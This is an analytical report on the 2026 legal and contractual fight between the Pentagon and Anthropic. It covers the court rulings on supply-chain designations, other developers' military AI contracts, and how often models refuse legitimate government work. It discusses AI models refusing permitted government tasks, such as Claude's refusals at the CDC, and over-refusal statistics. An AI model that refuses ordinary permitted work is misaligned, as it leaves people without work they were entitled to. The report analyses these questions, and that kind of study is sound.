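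Senate Democrats had already kept their chamber's version from reaching the floor because they objected to the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* still urged Congress to include strong limits. So the limits had apparently not become law by then, and the two chambers still had to agree on a text.

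Even the strictest of these proposals regulates what the Pentagon may do with AI but leaves open whether the model should refuse prohibited orders. O'Keefe and colleagues propose a compulsory test for government AI agents, which would remove the sales advantage of a model that obeys every instruction. Without such a test, a developer could comply with a ban on AI surveillance and still sell the Pentagon a model that would conduct surveillance if ordered.

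## What the courts allow a government to do to a supplier that refuses

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes on 3 March 2026. Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck one down on 27 August. On 25 September the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other by two votes to one, partly because of restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude. Nobody in either case argued that the Pentagon had to keep buying Claude. The judges disagreed about what else it could do to a supplier that had turned down its terms.

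### Two statutes and two courts

Congress wrote the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it feared that enemies could attack military systems through the global supply chain. A Senate report on the bill mentioned counterfeit and malicious code. In 2012 the department's instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and defines the risk more broadly.

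| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do, besides sabotage and adding malicious functions | "Otherwise subvert" a national security system | Extract data from an information technology product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Who can exclude the supplier | The Secretary of War | The head of an agency |
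| Where the supplier can sue | A district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Result for Anthropic | Struck down | Upheld, 2–1 |

Under either statute, the official must find in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The 2018 Act also entitles the supplier to notice and a chance to respond beforehand. The agency can postpone both if national security urgently requires it.

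Anthropic needed two lawsuits because only the D.C. Circuit can hear challenges under the 2018 Act. It went to the district court in California to challenge the designation under the older statute, President Trump's order to all federal agencies, and Hegseth's announcement that military contractors could not do business with the company.

### The first orders, in March and April

On 26 March, Lin issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts until the court decides the case. It suspended the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under the older statute, which restored the situation as it was on 27 February, before the two posts. The department did not have to use Claude and could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western states, on 2 April, but did not ask for an emergency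 halt to the injunction. The sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

In the other case, Anthropic asked the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit to suspend the second designation while it considered the matter. The court refused on 8 April. According to a summary of the case, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtained AI during a war. The court did agree to hear the case quickly.

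Under these two orders, Anthropic could not supply the Pentagon, and contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. But MeriTalk reported that contractors could use it elsewhere and that other agencies could still buy it. The final rulings five months later kept much the same division.

### Why the California court struck down the first designation

Lin decided the case without a trial because the important facts were undisputed. She ruled against the government on three main grounds, and any one of them would have given Anthropic a substantial victory.

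The first was retaliation. The First Amendment forbids the government to punish a company for criticising it, so Lin asked whether Anthropic's public statements were a substantial motive for the three measures, and whether the government would have taken them anyway. The government argued, reasonably, that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and was punished only when it refused to drop its restrictions. Lin answered that the restrictions had also been in place for two years, during which the department gave Anthropic a high security clearance. Officials first raised the idea of a supply chain risk after the negotiations had become public, and they announced the punishment the day after Amodei published his refusal.

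Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as a customer. If an agency cancels a contract because of something the contractor said, a court weighs the contractor's right to free speech against the agency's need to run its operations. Lin declined to use this more lenient test because the government had gone further than an unhappy customer would when it forbade every federal agency to use Anthropic and told other companies to avoid it. She added that the government would have lost under the lenient test too, since its measures covered agencies with no role in national security. She also noted that officials were by then discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, in sensitive work. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought that Anthropic might sabotage its software.

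Lin's second ground was that Anthropic had no chance to defend itself. The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give a company notice and hear its reply before labelling it a security threat and barring it from federal work. A reply might have made a difference here, because Michael's memorandum was based on the mistaken belief that Anthropic could alter or disable Claude during an operation. Lin relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision of 18 August, which held that the Pentagon should have heard from Hesai before listing it as a "Chinese military company".

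Her third ground was that the department had not complied with the statute. The statute is aimed at "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms", she wrote, and a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly. The department had also broken its own rules, which require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was running the negotiations. The statute also requires the letters sent to congressional committees to discuss what milder measures were considered, but none of the six identical letters Hegseth sent did so.

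Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president's order violated the separation of powers, and dismissed some claims against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry it out. But she held that Anthropic was entitled to a permanent injunction and refused the government's request to delay it for seven days. As in March, the government could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

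The ruling strongly protects a supplier that states its limits openly. It is less clear how much it would help the next supplier, because the government's conduct made this case easy for Lin to decide. Officials announced the punishment on social media, insulted the company's politics, and wrote the justification afterwards. A future secretary who took legal advice first could avoid most of those mistakes.

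### Why the D.C. Circuit upheld the second

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic, including one from 149 former judges and another from Catholic moral theologians. Only Thayer's brief supported the government. Thayer argued that a supplier's power to withhold or alter critical technology can be a risk even if the supplier does not intend sabotage, and the majority reached a similar conclusion.

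The majority began with the text of the 2018 Act, under which a supply chain risk exists if "any person" may "manipulate" the design or operation of a product so as to "deny" its function. Katsas and Rao held that this does not require a bad motive. They were willing to assume that Anthropic had noble intentions, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

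The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic, by its own admission, "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks that it does not want the model to perform. The court's examples included Anthropic having blocked Claude from making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, and Claude's constitution. It quoted Amodei's account of how training on high-level principles gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". The court treated this training, which Anthropic presents as a safety measure, as part of the case for a security risk.

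Two further facts persuaded the majority that the risk was real. The restrictions had stopped Claude from doing work for government users more than once. There had also been a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation, which left the department unsure whether the model "would perform as needed and intended". Anthropic pointed out that it had no kill switch. The majority replied that Anthropic could still shape the behaviour of the new versions the department would need.

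The 2018 Act allows an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. An obvious alternative was to examine how each contractor used Claude and exclude it only where a refusal could do serious harm. The majority thought that Hegseth could prefer "a clean break" to the delay and expense of that inquiry. This makes the requirement rather weak, because examining individual uses will nearly always take longer than banning all of them, and an agency could therefore give the same reason in almost any case.

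The majority also excused the lack of warning. The department had sent Anthropic its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had responded, and Hegseth had refused to reconsider on 3 June. Katsas and Rao concluded that an earlier hearing would not have helped, since Anthropic had made its case and lost. They held that the Constitution allowed the department to act before hearing from Anthropic because it needed to move quickly. But a reply is likely to carry more weight before a secretary publicly declares his decision final, as Hegseth did in his post of 27 February.

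The majority agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety. It found that the department had acted because Anthropic would not accept a clause the department regarded as essential, and that the company's support for more regulation of AI was not the reason. Lin had been mainly concerned with Anthropic's public criticism of the contract demand itself, which Michael's memorandum listed among the reasons the risk had grown. As the majority's reasoning implies, Hegseth would probably have tolerated Anthropic's views on regulation if it had signed, but he may still have punished the company more severely because it refused in public.

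### Judge Henderson's dissent

The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government. Her dissent in September focused on the word "manipulate", which comes at the end of a list in the 2018 Act that includes "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". Henderson argued that the surrounding words limit it to intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. Lawyers often read lists this way, so a courtroom ban on "knives, guns and other objects" would not cover umbrellas.

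The majority can fairly reply that Congress had the 2010 statute as a model when it passed the 2018 Act, and replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Such changes usually mean that Congress wanted a broader law. However, Congress could have intended to cover a careless employee or a criminal gang, neither of which is an adversary of the United States in the usual sense, without intending to cover a supplier that openly limits its own product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the court for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its decision when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind.

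Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will face the same choice: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She concluded that the Act was never meant for a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

Her warning about the majority's definition seems right. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, at least those for help with nerve agents. On a literal reading of the definition, each of them manipulates its product to deny a function. The Pentagon could therefore find the same kind of risk in any of its AI suppliers, and in practice the secretary would decide which ones to exclude. An exclusion must be necessary for national security, which ought to prevent abuse of this power, but the majority left that judgment largely to the secretary as well.

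### Contract limits in one ruling, trained limits in the other

The two rulings seem to describe different products. Lin found that the military's usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. Katsas described a model with built-in restrictions that had already stopped government work.

Both descriptions are largely true, because the two bans were contract terms and the refusals come from training. Each court also acknowledged both kinds of limit. Lin listed training among Claude's protections, and the D.C. Circuit called the two bans contractual.

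The rulings are harder to reconcile on how much the refusals show about the military's version, Claude Gov. The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention came from the commercial model, and Anthropic has given no assurance that the constitution fully describes Claude Gov. The majority's evidence about training is therefore stronger for commercial Claude than for Claude Gov, though it has some bearing on contractors, who may use the commercial model in their Pentagon work.

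The judges also drew different conclusions from the overseas operation that an Anthropic executive had asked about. Lin saw no sign that the company had tried to interfere, while according to Katsas, a dispute about the contract raised doubts about whether Claude would work. But that dispute could not have made the existing model fail. It could cause a failure only indirectly, if Anthropic disliked the operation enough to train its next model to refuse similar work.

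The main disagreement is over how much evidence a secretary needs before acting on a fear about a model that nobody has built yet. Lin found no "articulable basis" for thinking that Anthropic would sabotage such a model. For the majority, an openly trained refusal was enough under the 2018 Act, even without sabotage. Bot Mutiny reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute.

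### The legal position of a built-in refusal

If the D.C. Circuit's decision stands, a built-in refusal is legally riskier for a developer than a usage policy. The 2018 Act's definition covers denying a function of the product, which training can do but a contract clause alone can't. A developer that forbids twenty uses in its contract but delivers a model that carries out every instruction might fall outside the definition. A developer that signs an "any lawful use" clause but delivers a model that declines a few lawful tasks would fall within it. The Pentagon would probably be happier with the second developer, at least until the model refused something important.

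The older statute treats the two kinds of limit more evenly. On Lin's narrow reading, an openly disclosed refusal is no more sabotage than an openly stated contract term. Even on that reading, a refusal could count as subversion if the developer hid it from the buyer and designed it to make a military system fail.

Neither case involved a model that refused an illegal order. Suppose the president's staff told a government model to collect the tax returns of the three hundred campaigners without the signed requests that the law requires, and the model refused. The majority's definition has no exception for unlawful instructions, so the training that caused the refusal would still count as denying a function. To exclude the developer, an agency would have to argue that national security required a model that would break the law, and even very deferential judges would probably find that hard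 to accept. The staff might have more success citing a different refusal, such as one that delayed routine intelligence work.

Under the decision, a developer therefore can't know in advance which legitimacy-based refusals an agency will cite. It could reduce the risk by having the model refuse only clearly illegal orders. A refusal of lawful surveillance, which Amodei wanted by contract, would be much riskier if Anthropic trained it into the model.

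### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or by the full D.C. Circuit (en banc). Anthropic argues that the decision gives the Secretary of War "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argues that the decision conflicts with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own earlier cases and Lin's ruling, and that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* highlights a broader warning that American companies could now be punished for refusing Pentagon demands.

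The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear it, because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence for a forecast, and appeals courts reject most petitions for a rehearing by the full court. But a rehearing is more likely than usual here because the panel was divided, it read a recent statute broadly, and its ruling conflicts with another court's.

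The government's Ninth Circuit appeal, which the two sides had paused only until the D.C. Circuit ruled, concerned Lin's temporary order of March. Her August judgment has since superseded that order, so the government would normally have to appeal the judgment itself to overturn her reasoning. Bot Mutiny noted that WIRED expected both rulings to face years of appeals.

If both decisions survived, they would conflict over the Constitution but not over the meaning of a statute, since each court interpreted a different one. Lin held that Anthropic was entitled to a hearing before the designation and that officials had punished it for speech, while the D.C. Circuit rejected both claims on much the same facts. The Supreme Court would have more reason to settle those constitutional questions than to decide what "manipulate" means in one procurement law.

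### What a developer can now expect

A developer that refuses the Pentagon's terms will probably lose the contract and is unlikely to get it back in court. Even in its California case, Anthropic did not ask for its contract back. The First Amendment gives a contractor some protection if an agency drops it purely because of its opinions. But if the two sides also failed to agree on terms, the agency can easily give that as its reason, and a court would judge the decision under the lenient test.

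Losing the contract may matter less than losing the department's other suppliers as customers. Many military users reached Claude through Palantir, so a developer could survive without a direct contract if contractors could still build on its model. The designation upheld by the D.C. Circuit rules this out for Pentagon work, and it will stay in force unless a court overturns it or the department withdraws it. A later secretary who wanted to exclude another developer could use the 2018 Act alone, give proper notice, and say nothing about the company's politics. Lin's interpretation of the older statute would then be no obstacle, and retaliation would be much harder to prove.

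The measures with the widest reach have the weakest legal basis. The government conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, and Lin held that the president's order to every agency was unlawful retaliation. An administration could try to get a similar result by having each agency head make a separate finding under the 2018 Act. The Secretary of Veterans Affairs, for example, would have to explain how using a model to draft benefits letters endangers national security.

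A developer that wants to keep some refusals can make an accusation of sabotage hard to sustain by telling the department beforehand what its model will decline. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, that disclosure would also be written evidence of a supply chain risk. The company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to train fewer refusals into the models it sells to the military, or to stay out of that market until the full court decides whether to rehear the case.

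## What other developers agreed to, and whether Claude could be replaced

A developer that wants to sell to the US government and keep some refusals in its models needs to know what the government will insist on. Officials put their demands in writing twice in early 2026, and both times they were much stricter about suppliers' policies than about how suppliers train their models.

### The government's written demands

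In the Department of War's (2026) strategy memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth asked for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave acquisition officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. His only demand bearing on training was that the department avoid models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with truthful answers. This does not obviously cover a refusal to help with surveillance, because declining a task is different from distorting the facts. But an official could stretch it to cover one, much as Michael did in March when he complained of a "policy bias" in Claude.

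Hegseth also wanted the newest models in service within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. The deadline probably helps built-in refusals survive, because it leaves a developer little time to train a separate, more obedient version, so the department will tend to get something close to the public model. Its testers will also have little time to find out what the new model refuses to do. Hegseth accepted that risk, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". His department later argued in court that Claude was too unpredictable to trust, which is hard to reconcile with his statement.

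Other parts of the memorandum would make suppliers easier to replace. GenAI.mil, the platform Anthropic and the department were discussing when their dispute began, was to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading models at every level of classification. Hegseth told programme managers to build AI systems from parts that another company could replace without the main contractor's help. But in January, Claude was the only model in the department's classified systems.

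On 6 March, two days after Anthropic received its designation letter, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Under the clause, an AI system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of its supplier's "discretionary policies", which is more direct about refusals than anything in Hegseth's memorandum. But GSA added in the clause's next sentence that suppliers would not have to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned.

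Suppliers would most likely have had to switch off their filters and change the standing instructions they give a model, while GSA would have accepted refusals that came from training. The word "discretionary" also matters, because a model that declined to fetch the three hundred campaigners' tax returns without the signed requests would be applying a statute, not a company policy. If it declined to collect their public posts, the supplier could defend the refusal only by saying that it came from training. An agency and a supplier could also have agreed to change this part of the clause for a particular order.

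Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, explain that GSA dropped the ban after three months, in the revised draft of 17 June, following heavy criticism from industry. GSA also replaced the licence to use a system for any lawful purpose with one that covered only the commercially available features a contract needs. The government would therefore be buying the model as sold commercially, including its refusals. Pullin and colleagues still advised contractors to keep a record of government queries that a model declines, in case of a dispute.

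GSA's final version took effect on 19 October. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes many changes to the text but does not report that the ban was restored. The clause still overrides suppliers' own terms wherever the two conflict, as the law firm Wiley Rein pointed out in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The government may test a model for bias, safety or anything else it chooses, and may stop using it at any time.

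Suppliers must also warn the government within seven days if a change materially weakens a model's guardrails. GSA had included a version of this duty in March, alongside the ban on refusals. It seems to have wanted the models it paid for to have guardrails, but not to refuse its staff's requests on a supplier's authority.

### Three contracts for classified work

By the end of April, three of Anthropic's rivals had agreed to let the military use their models on classified networks. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported on 23 February that a defence official had confirmed xAI's agreement. OpenAI announced its agreement on 27 February, hours after President Trump's order against Anthropic, and Google followed on 27 April.

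None of them has published a complete contract. OpenAI released extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes some of Google's terms, which the news site The Information obtained. Little is public about xAI's terms beyond the officials' description. The table shows what is known.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
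| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | "All lawful use" | "All lawful purposes", with stated limits | "Any lawful government purpose" |
| Limits in the contract | None reported | On domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and other high-stakes decisions | A statement that mass surveillance and autonomous weapons need human oversight |
| Limits in the deployment | None reported | Cloud only, with cleared OpenAI staff involved | None reported |
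| Limits in the model | Unknown | OpenAI supplies only safety-trained models | Unknown |
| Who can change the safeguards | Unknown | OpenAI | Google must adjust settings and filters when the government asks |

OpenAI kept the most control. It runs a "safety stack", layers of software and rules around the model, which includes classifiers that scan for forbidden uses and that OpenAI can update while the system is in service. Anthropic had nothing like this on Claude Gov. OpenAI wrote, with some justification, that other developers had cut back their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies.

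Michael most feared a supplier that could change a system in the middle of an operation. Yet the department signed OpenAI's published terms, which fit that description better than Anthropic's arrangement did.

The contract's limits on weapons are looser than OpenAI's summary of them. One of OpenAI's listed red lines is "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems". In the extracts, the department agrees to this limit only where law, regulation or its own policy "requires human control". The department's directive on autonomous weapons is vague on that point, and the president has since told the department to rewrite it.

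OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules as they stood at signing. But in the published extracts, the directive's date appears only in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control has no date, so the department could argue that a new policy changes what it permits. The unpublished parts of the contract may settle this.

OpenAI relies at least as much on keeping its models in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. That is true of a drone whose radio link the enemy has jammed, but a drone with a working link could still take its targets from a model in a data centre.

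The surveillance terms are stronger, and they make the break with Anthropic more puzzling. On 2 March, the day Michael signed off his memorandum against Anthropic, OpenAI announced additional language that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially. Amodei had worried about almost exactly this use of purchased data, because it is often legal. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement.

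If staff ordered the files on three hundred campaigners through the Pentagon, the order would appear to breach this language, which, unlike Anthropic's ban, does not depend on the word "mass". But the words "deliberate" and "intentionally" leave out information that a model collects by accident, an issue Anthropic had raised in its emails. The new language also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", which a government lawyer could try to read as permitting whatever the law permits.

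Personal relations may help explain why the department accepted this from OpenAI and not from Anthropic. In *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, Goldman (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's national security officials told staff that Amodei had offended the department's leaders, partly through his blog posts. The drafting probably mattered too. OpenAI's contract first allows use for all lawful purposes and then presents most of its limits as things the law already requires, so the department could sign it without conceding that a supplier may forbid something legal. Amodei called the result "safety theater". If the department's lawyers take the permissive reading, he will have been largely right about the contract, but his phrase fits the cloud restriction and the classifiers less well because OpenAI operates those itself.

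### What happens if OpenAI's model declines a task

A few hours before OpenAI announced the deal, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that under the terms on offer, the government would not force OpenAI to make the model perform a task it had refused. Goldman learned this from a person at the meeting and a written summary of it.

This is the best evidence that the Pentagon has knowingly bought a model that can refuse, but it is second-hand and describes an offer made before the deal was final. The published extracts contain no such promise, although OpenAI does claim "full discretion" over its safety stack and rules out models without safety training. Even if the promise is in the contract, it limits only what the department can demand of OpenAI, so if OpenAI's model declines a request, a commander can give it to Grok instead.

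Altman did not want staff to think this gave them a say in military decisions. At another meeting, on 3 March, he cited the strikes on Iran and the raid on Venezuela and told them, "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’*. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI decides months ahead what kinds of request its models will decline, and then takes no position on any particular strike. Anthropic had described its own two exceptions in much the same way.

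In Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*, Altman also acknowledged a concern that a future dispute could expose OpenAI to the same designation. The D.C. Circuit's ruling has since made that concern more reasonable, because a later secretary could cite OpenAI's trained refusals against the company even if the department had once promised to tolerate them.

### Google, xAI and the later suppliers

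Google's limits are mostly a statement of intent. In the contract wording eWeek quotes, the parties agree that the model "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. OpenAI's contract uses "shall not", which lawyers treat as an obligation. Google also has no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

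The more important term, which 9to5Google quotes, requires Google to help with "adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request". "Settings and filters" most naturally means software around the model, which engineers can change without retraining it. On that reading, Gemini would still refuse whatever it was trained to refuse. If the phrase also covers supplying a version of Gemini trained to refuse less, the government controls those refusals too.

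Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's Pentagon contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Nearly 600 Google employees had signed an open letter against it (Fortune, 2026), but the company did not back down as it had over Project Maven. In a public statement printed by 9to5Google, Google said it remained committed to the view that AI needs appropriate human oversight in both disputed areas.

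In February, after an internal ethics review, Google did withdraw from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, according to Tom's Hardware. A supplier that accepts "any lawful use" of an existing product can still refuse to build a new one. This matters less with a general-purpose model, because the military can use it in many ways without asking the developer to build anything.

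xAI seems to have been the easiest to deal with. By mid-February it had told the Pentagon that it was "ok with 'all lawful use' at any classification level", according to a source for Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). No exceptions have come to light. That does not make Grok a fully obedient model in the strong sense, since the company could have signed this clause without knowing everything its model will decline.

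Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and the start-up Reflection later joined the three companies above in having classified agreements, according to a headline collected in FeedBagel's *xAI's Grok AI Model Approved for Use in Pentagon Classified Systems*. Their terms are not public. The terms may hardly matter for open-weight models, which Nvidia releases and Reflection aims to build, because the department could train the refusals out itself.

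Because the relevant text is unpublished, outsiders can't answer several questions that matter for the three hundred campaigners: whether the models on classified networks had the same training as the public ones, who decides when human oversight is "appropriate", and whether the parties have changed the terms since signing. Reporters learned much of what they know because the parties were quarrelling in public. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests that contractors may be more careful about publicising disputes with the department after the D.C. Circuit's decision.

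### How hard Claude was to replace

In February a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive. Another had described rival models as "just behind" in specialised government work. Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI* says officials also considered Grok less advanced and less reliable than Claude, and admitted that replacing Claude with it would be a challenge. These admissions are fairly credible, because they weakened the Pentagon's position while it was still bargaining with Anthropic.

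The Pentagon still ordered the removal of Claude within 180 days, in line with the six months the president had allowed, and in autumn 2026 it said it had stopped using Anthropic's products. By then, a government version of Grok had supported strikes in the war with Iran through the Maven system. So the military could fight without Claude, at least with Grok in one of its main targeting tools. Whether it fought as well is unknown, because the department has published neither a comparison of the two models' errors nor the cost of the change.

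The Department of Health and Human Services gave Claude to its whole workforce in December 2025. After the president's order of 27 February, it began moving Elsa, a chatbot at the Food and Drug Administration, from Claude to Google's Gemini. But in October 2026 it announced that it would award Anthropic a temporary contract without competition. It argued that only Claude could meet its needs, including chat, drafting, summaries and data analysis, according to FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* (2026).

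Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, found this hard to believe. She told FedScoop that the notice described fairly general chatbot services and read like an admission of dependence. She explained the award by saying that changing suppliers would be "a pain". She is probably right, since Gemini can also draft and summarise. But a supplier is hard to remove once staff have built their work around its model and administrators have connected it to their systems, even when its rivals are equally capable.

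The health department also includes the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused government work in 2025. The department still rolled out Claude to everyone that December and asked to keep it ten months later. This is only modest evidence that the department minds refusals less than the Pentagon does, because most of its staff may never have encountered one and the notice was about continuity of service. But it does show that a government buyer can encounter some built-in refusals and still want more of the product.

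On 27 October, GSA announced a new deal that gives federal agencies 40% off Claude, with no minimum purchase. Agencies will pay for what they use, whereas the previous deal cost $1 per user, according to FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026). Their spending will therefore measure demand better than the earlier sign-ups did, when Claude was almost free.

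Judge Lin noted in August that officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's Mythos model in sensitive work, although the Pentagon had formally found Anthropic to be a security risk. The government had also placed export controls on Mythos 5 and on Claude Fable 5, another Anthropic model. Anthropic restored access to both at the start of July, after the government lifted the controls (Edwards, 2026, *Anthropic Restores Access to Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*). None of this shows that any agency relied on Mythos in an operation, but the officials' interest suggests that Anthropic kept some leverage wherever it had the best model for a job.

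That leverage depends on keeping the lead. If rivals were "just behind" in February, as one official put it, an agency that gave up Claude may have lost little in most of its work. By the break-even calculation, even a few mistaken refusals could cancel out a lead that small.

### Who had the stronger hand

The Pentagon got most of the contract language it wanted. All three of Anthropic's rivals whose terms are known accepted some version of "any lawful use". One official told Axios that the fight with Anthropic was useful for setting the tone of talks with the other developers. Altman said OpenAI had negotiated for similar terms to be offered to all the developers, but Google ended up with fewer protections. Either the Pentagon did not offer Google the same terms or Google did not insist on them.

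Timing may explain part of the difference, but what a developer wants from a contract seems to matter at least as much as how badly the buyer needs its model. OpenAI settled its terms in the week when the department was about to lose Claude and had only Grok lined up to replace it. Google signed two months later, when the department already had agreements with two rivals and needed a third supplier less urgently. But xAI signed first, while Claude was still the only model in the classified systems. Based on timing alone, xAI should have had the most bargaining power, yet nobody has reported it asking for anything.

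Built-in refusals survived these negotiations better than usage policies did. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention refusals, GSA exempted retraining even in its strictest draft, and Altman told staff that the Pentagon would accept them. This may be because officials can delete a clause quickly, while a developer needs time to train and test a different model, and the Pentagon wants every new release within 30 days.

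The department also has an easier way around a refusal, because it has several models on the same network and staff can take a task that one declines to another. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said after the Google deal that avoiding dependence on one vendor was a priority, according to Tom's Hardware. The department can therefore let each supplier keep its refusals, as long as the suppliers don't all refuse the same things. A refusal by Claude or OpenAI's model would help the three hundred campaigners only if every other model available to the president's staff also refused.

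## How often models refuse legitimate government work

Staff who can pass a refused task to another model still lose time, and they will remember which model delayed them. How much this matters depends on how often the model refuses work it should have done. The evidence comes from an incident at a US health agency, advertising by Anthropic, and several tests by universities and companies. Refusal rates in the tests range from almost zero to 98%, mainly because their questions differ so much.

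### Two error rates

A buyer needs to know what share of legitimate requests a model refuses and what share of improper requests it carries out.

A model that refuses fewer proper requests tends to help with more improper ones, because the two often look alike. Officers who vet people for security clearances, for instance, may ask for much the same searches as the president's aides. If the developer trains the model to be more suspicious of such requests, it will refuse more of both groups. To reduce both errors, the model needs better judgment or more information about who is asking and why.

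In 2025, Justin Cui and colleagues tested 32 models on toxic prompts and on harmless prompts that only looked toxic. The models that refused the toxic prompts most reliably also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between the models' rankings on the two sets of prompts, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### Why most refusals are mistaken

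Improper requests are probably rare in an ordinary government office. Suppose 10 of an agency's 100,000 requests are improper, and its model refuses 90% of those and 0.5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Refused | Carried out | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Improper requests | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Proper requests | About 500 | About 99,490 | 99,990 |

Fewer than 2% of the refusals are warranted, even though both error rates look acceptable. Staff will learn that refusals are nearly always mistaken and will look for ways around them. An inspector searching the log for abuses will have to read about 57 refusals for each abuse found.

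Training the model to catch the tenth improper request would barely change these proportions. Cutting the rate of mistaken refusals to 0.05% would leave about 50, and roughly one refusal in seven would be warranted. A developer that wants officials to take its model's refusals seriously should therefore focus mostly on reducing mistaken refusals.

The number of errors a model makes can mislead, because some errors do more harm than others. Five hundred short delays to legitimate work may do less harm than carrying out one improper order to compile files on three hundred of the president's opponents.

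The proportions also depend on who is using the model. If a tenth of 100,000 requests from a president's office were improper, the same model would refuse 9,000 improper requests and only 450 proper ones. That office would also have the strongest motive to complain that the model refuses too much, and its complaint would sound to outsiders much like an honest agency's.

### The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

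In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which was using the general commercial version of the model. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California attributed the refusals to the agency's use of that version instead of one tailored to government work. Anthropic told the court that once it learned of the problem, it worked promptly with outside partners and the government to let the agency use Claude in a way "appropriate to the CDC's mission and expertise".

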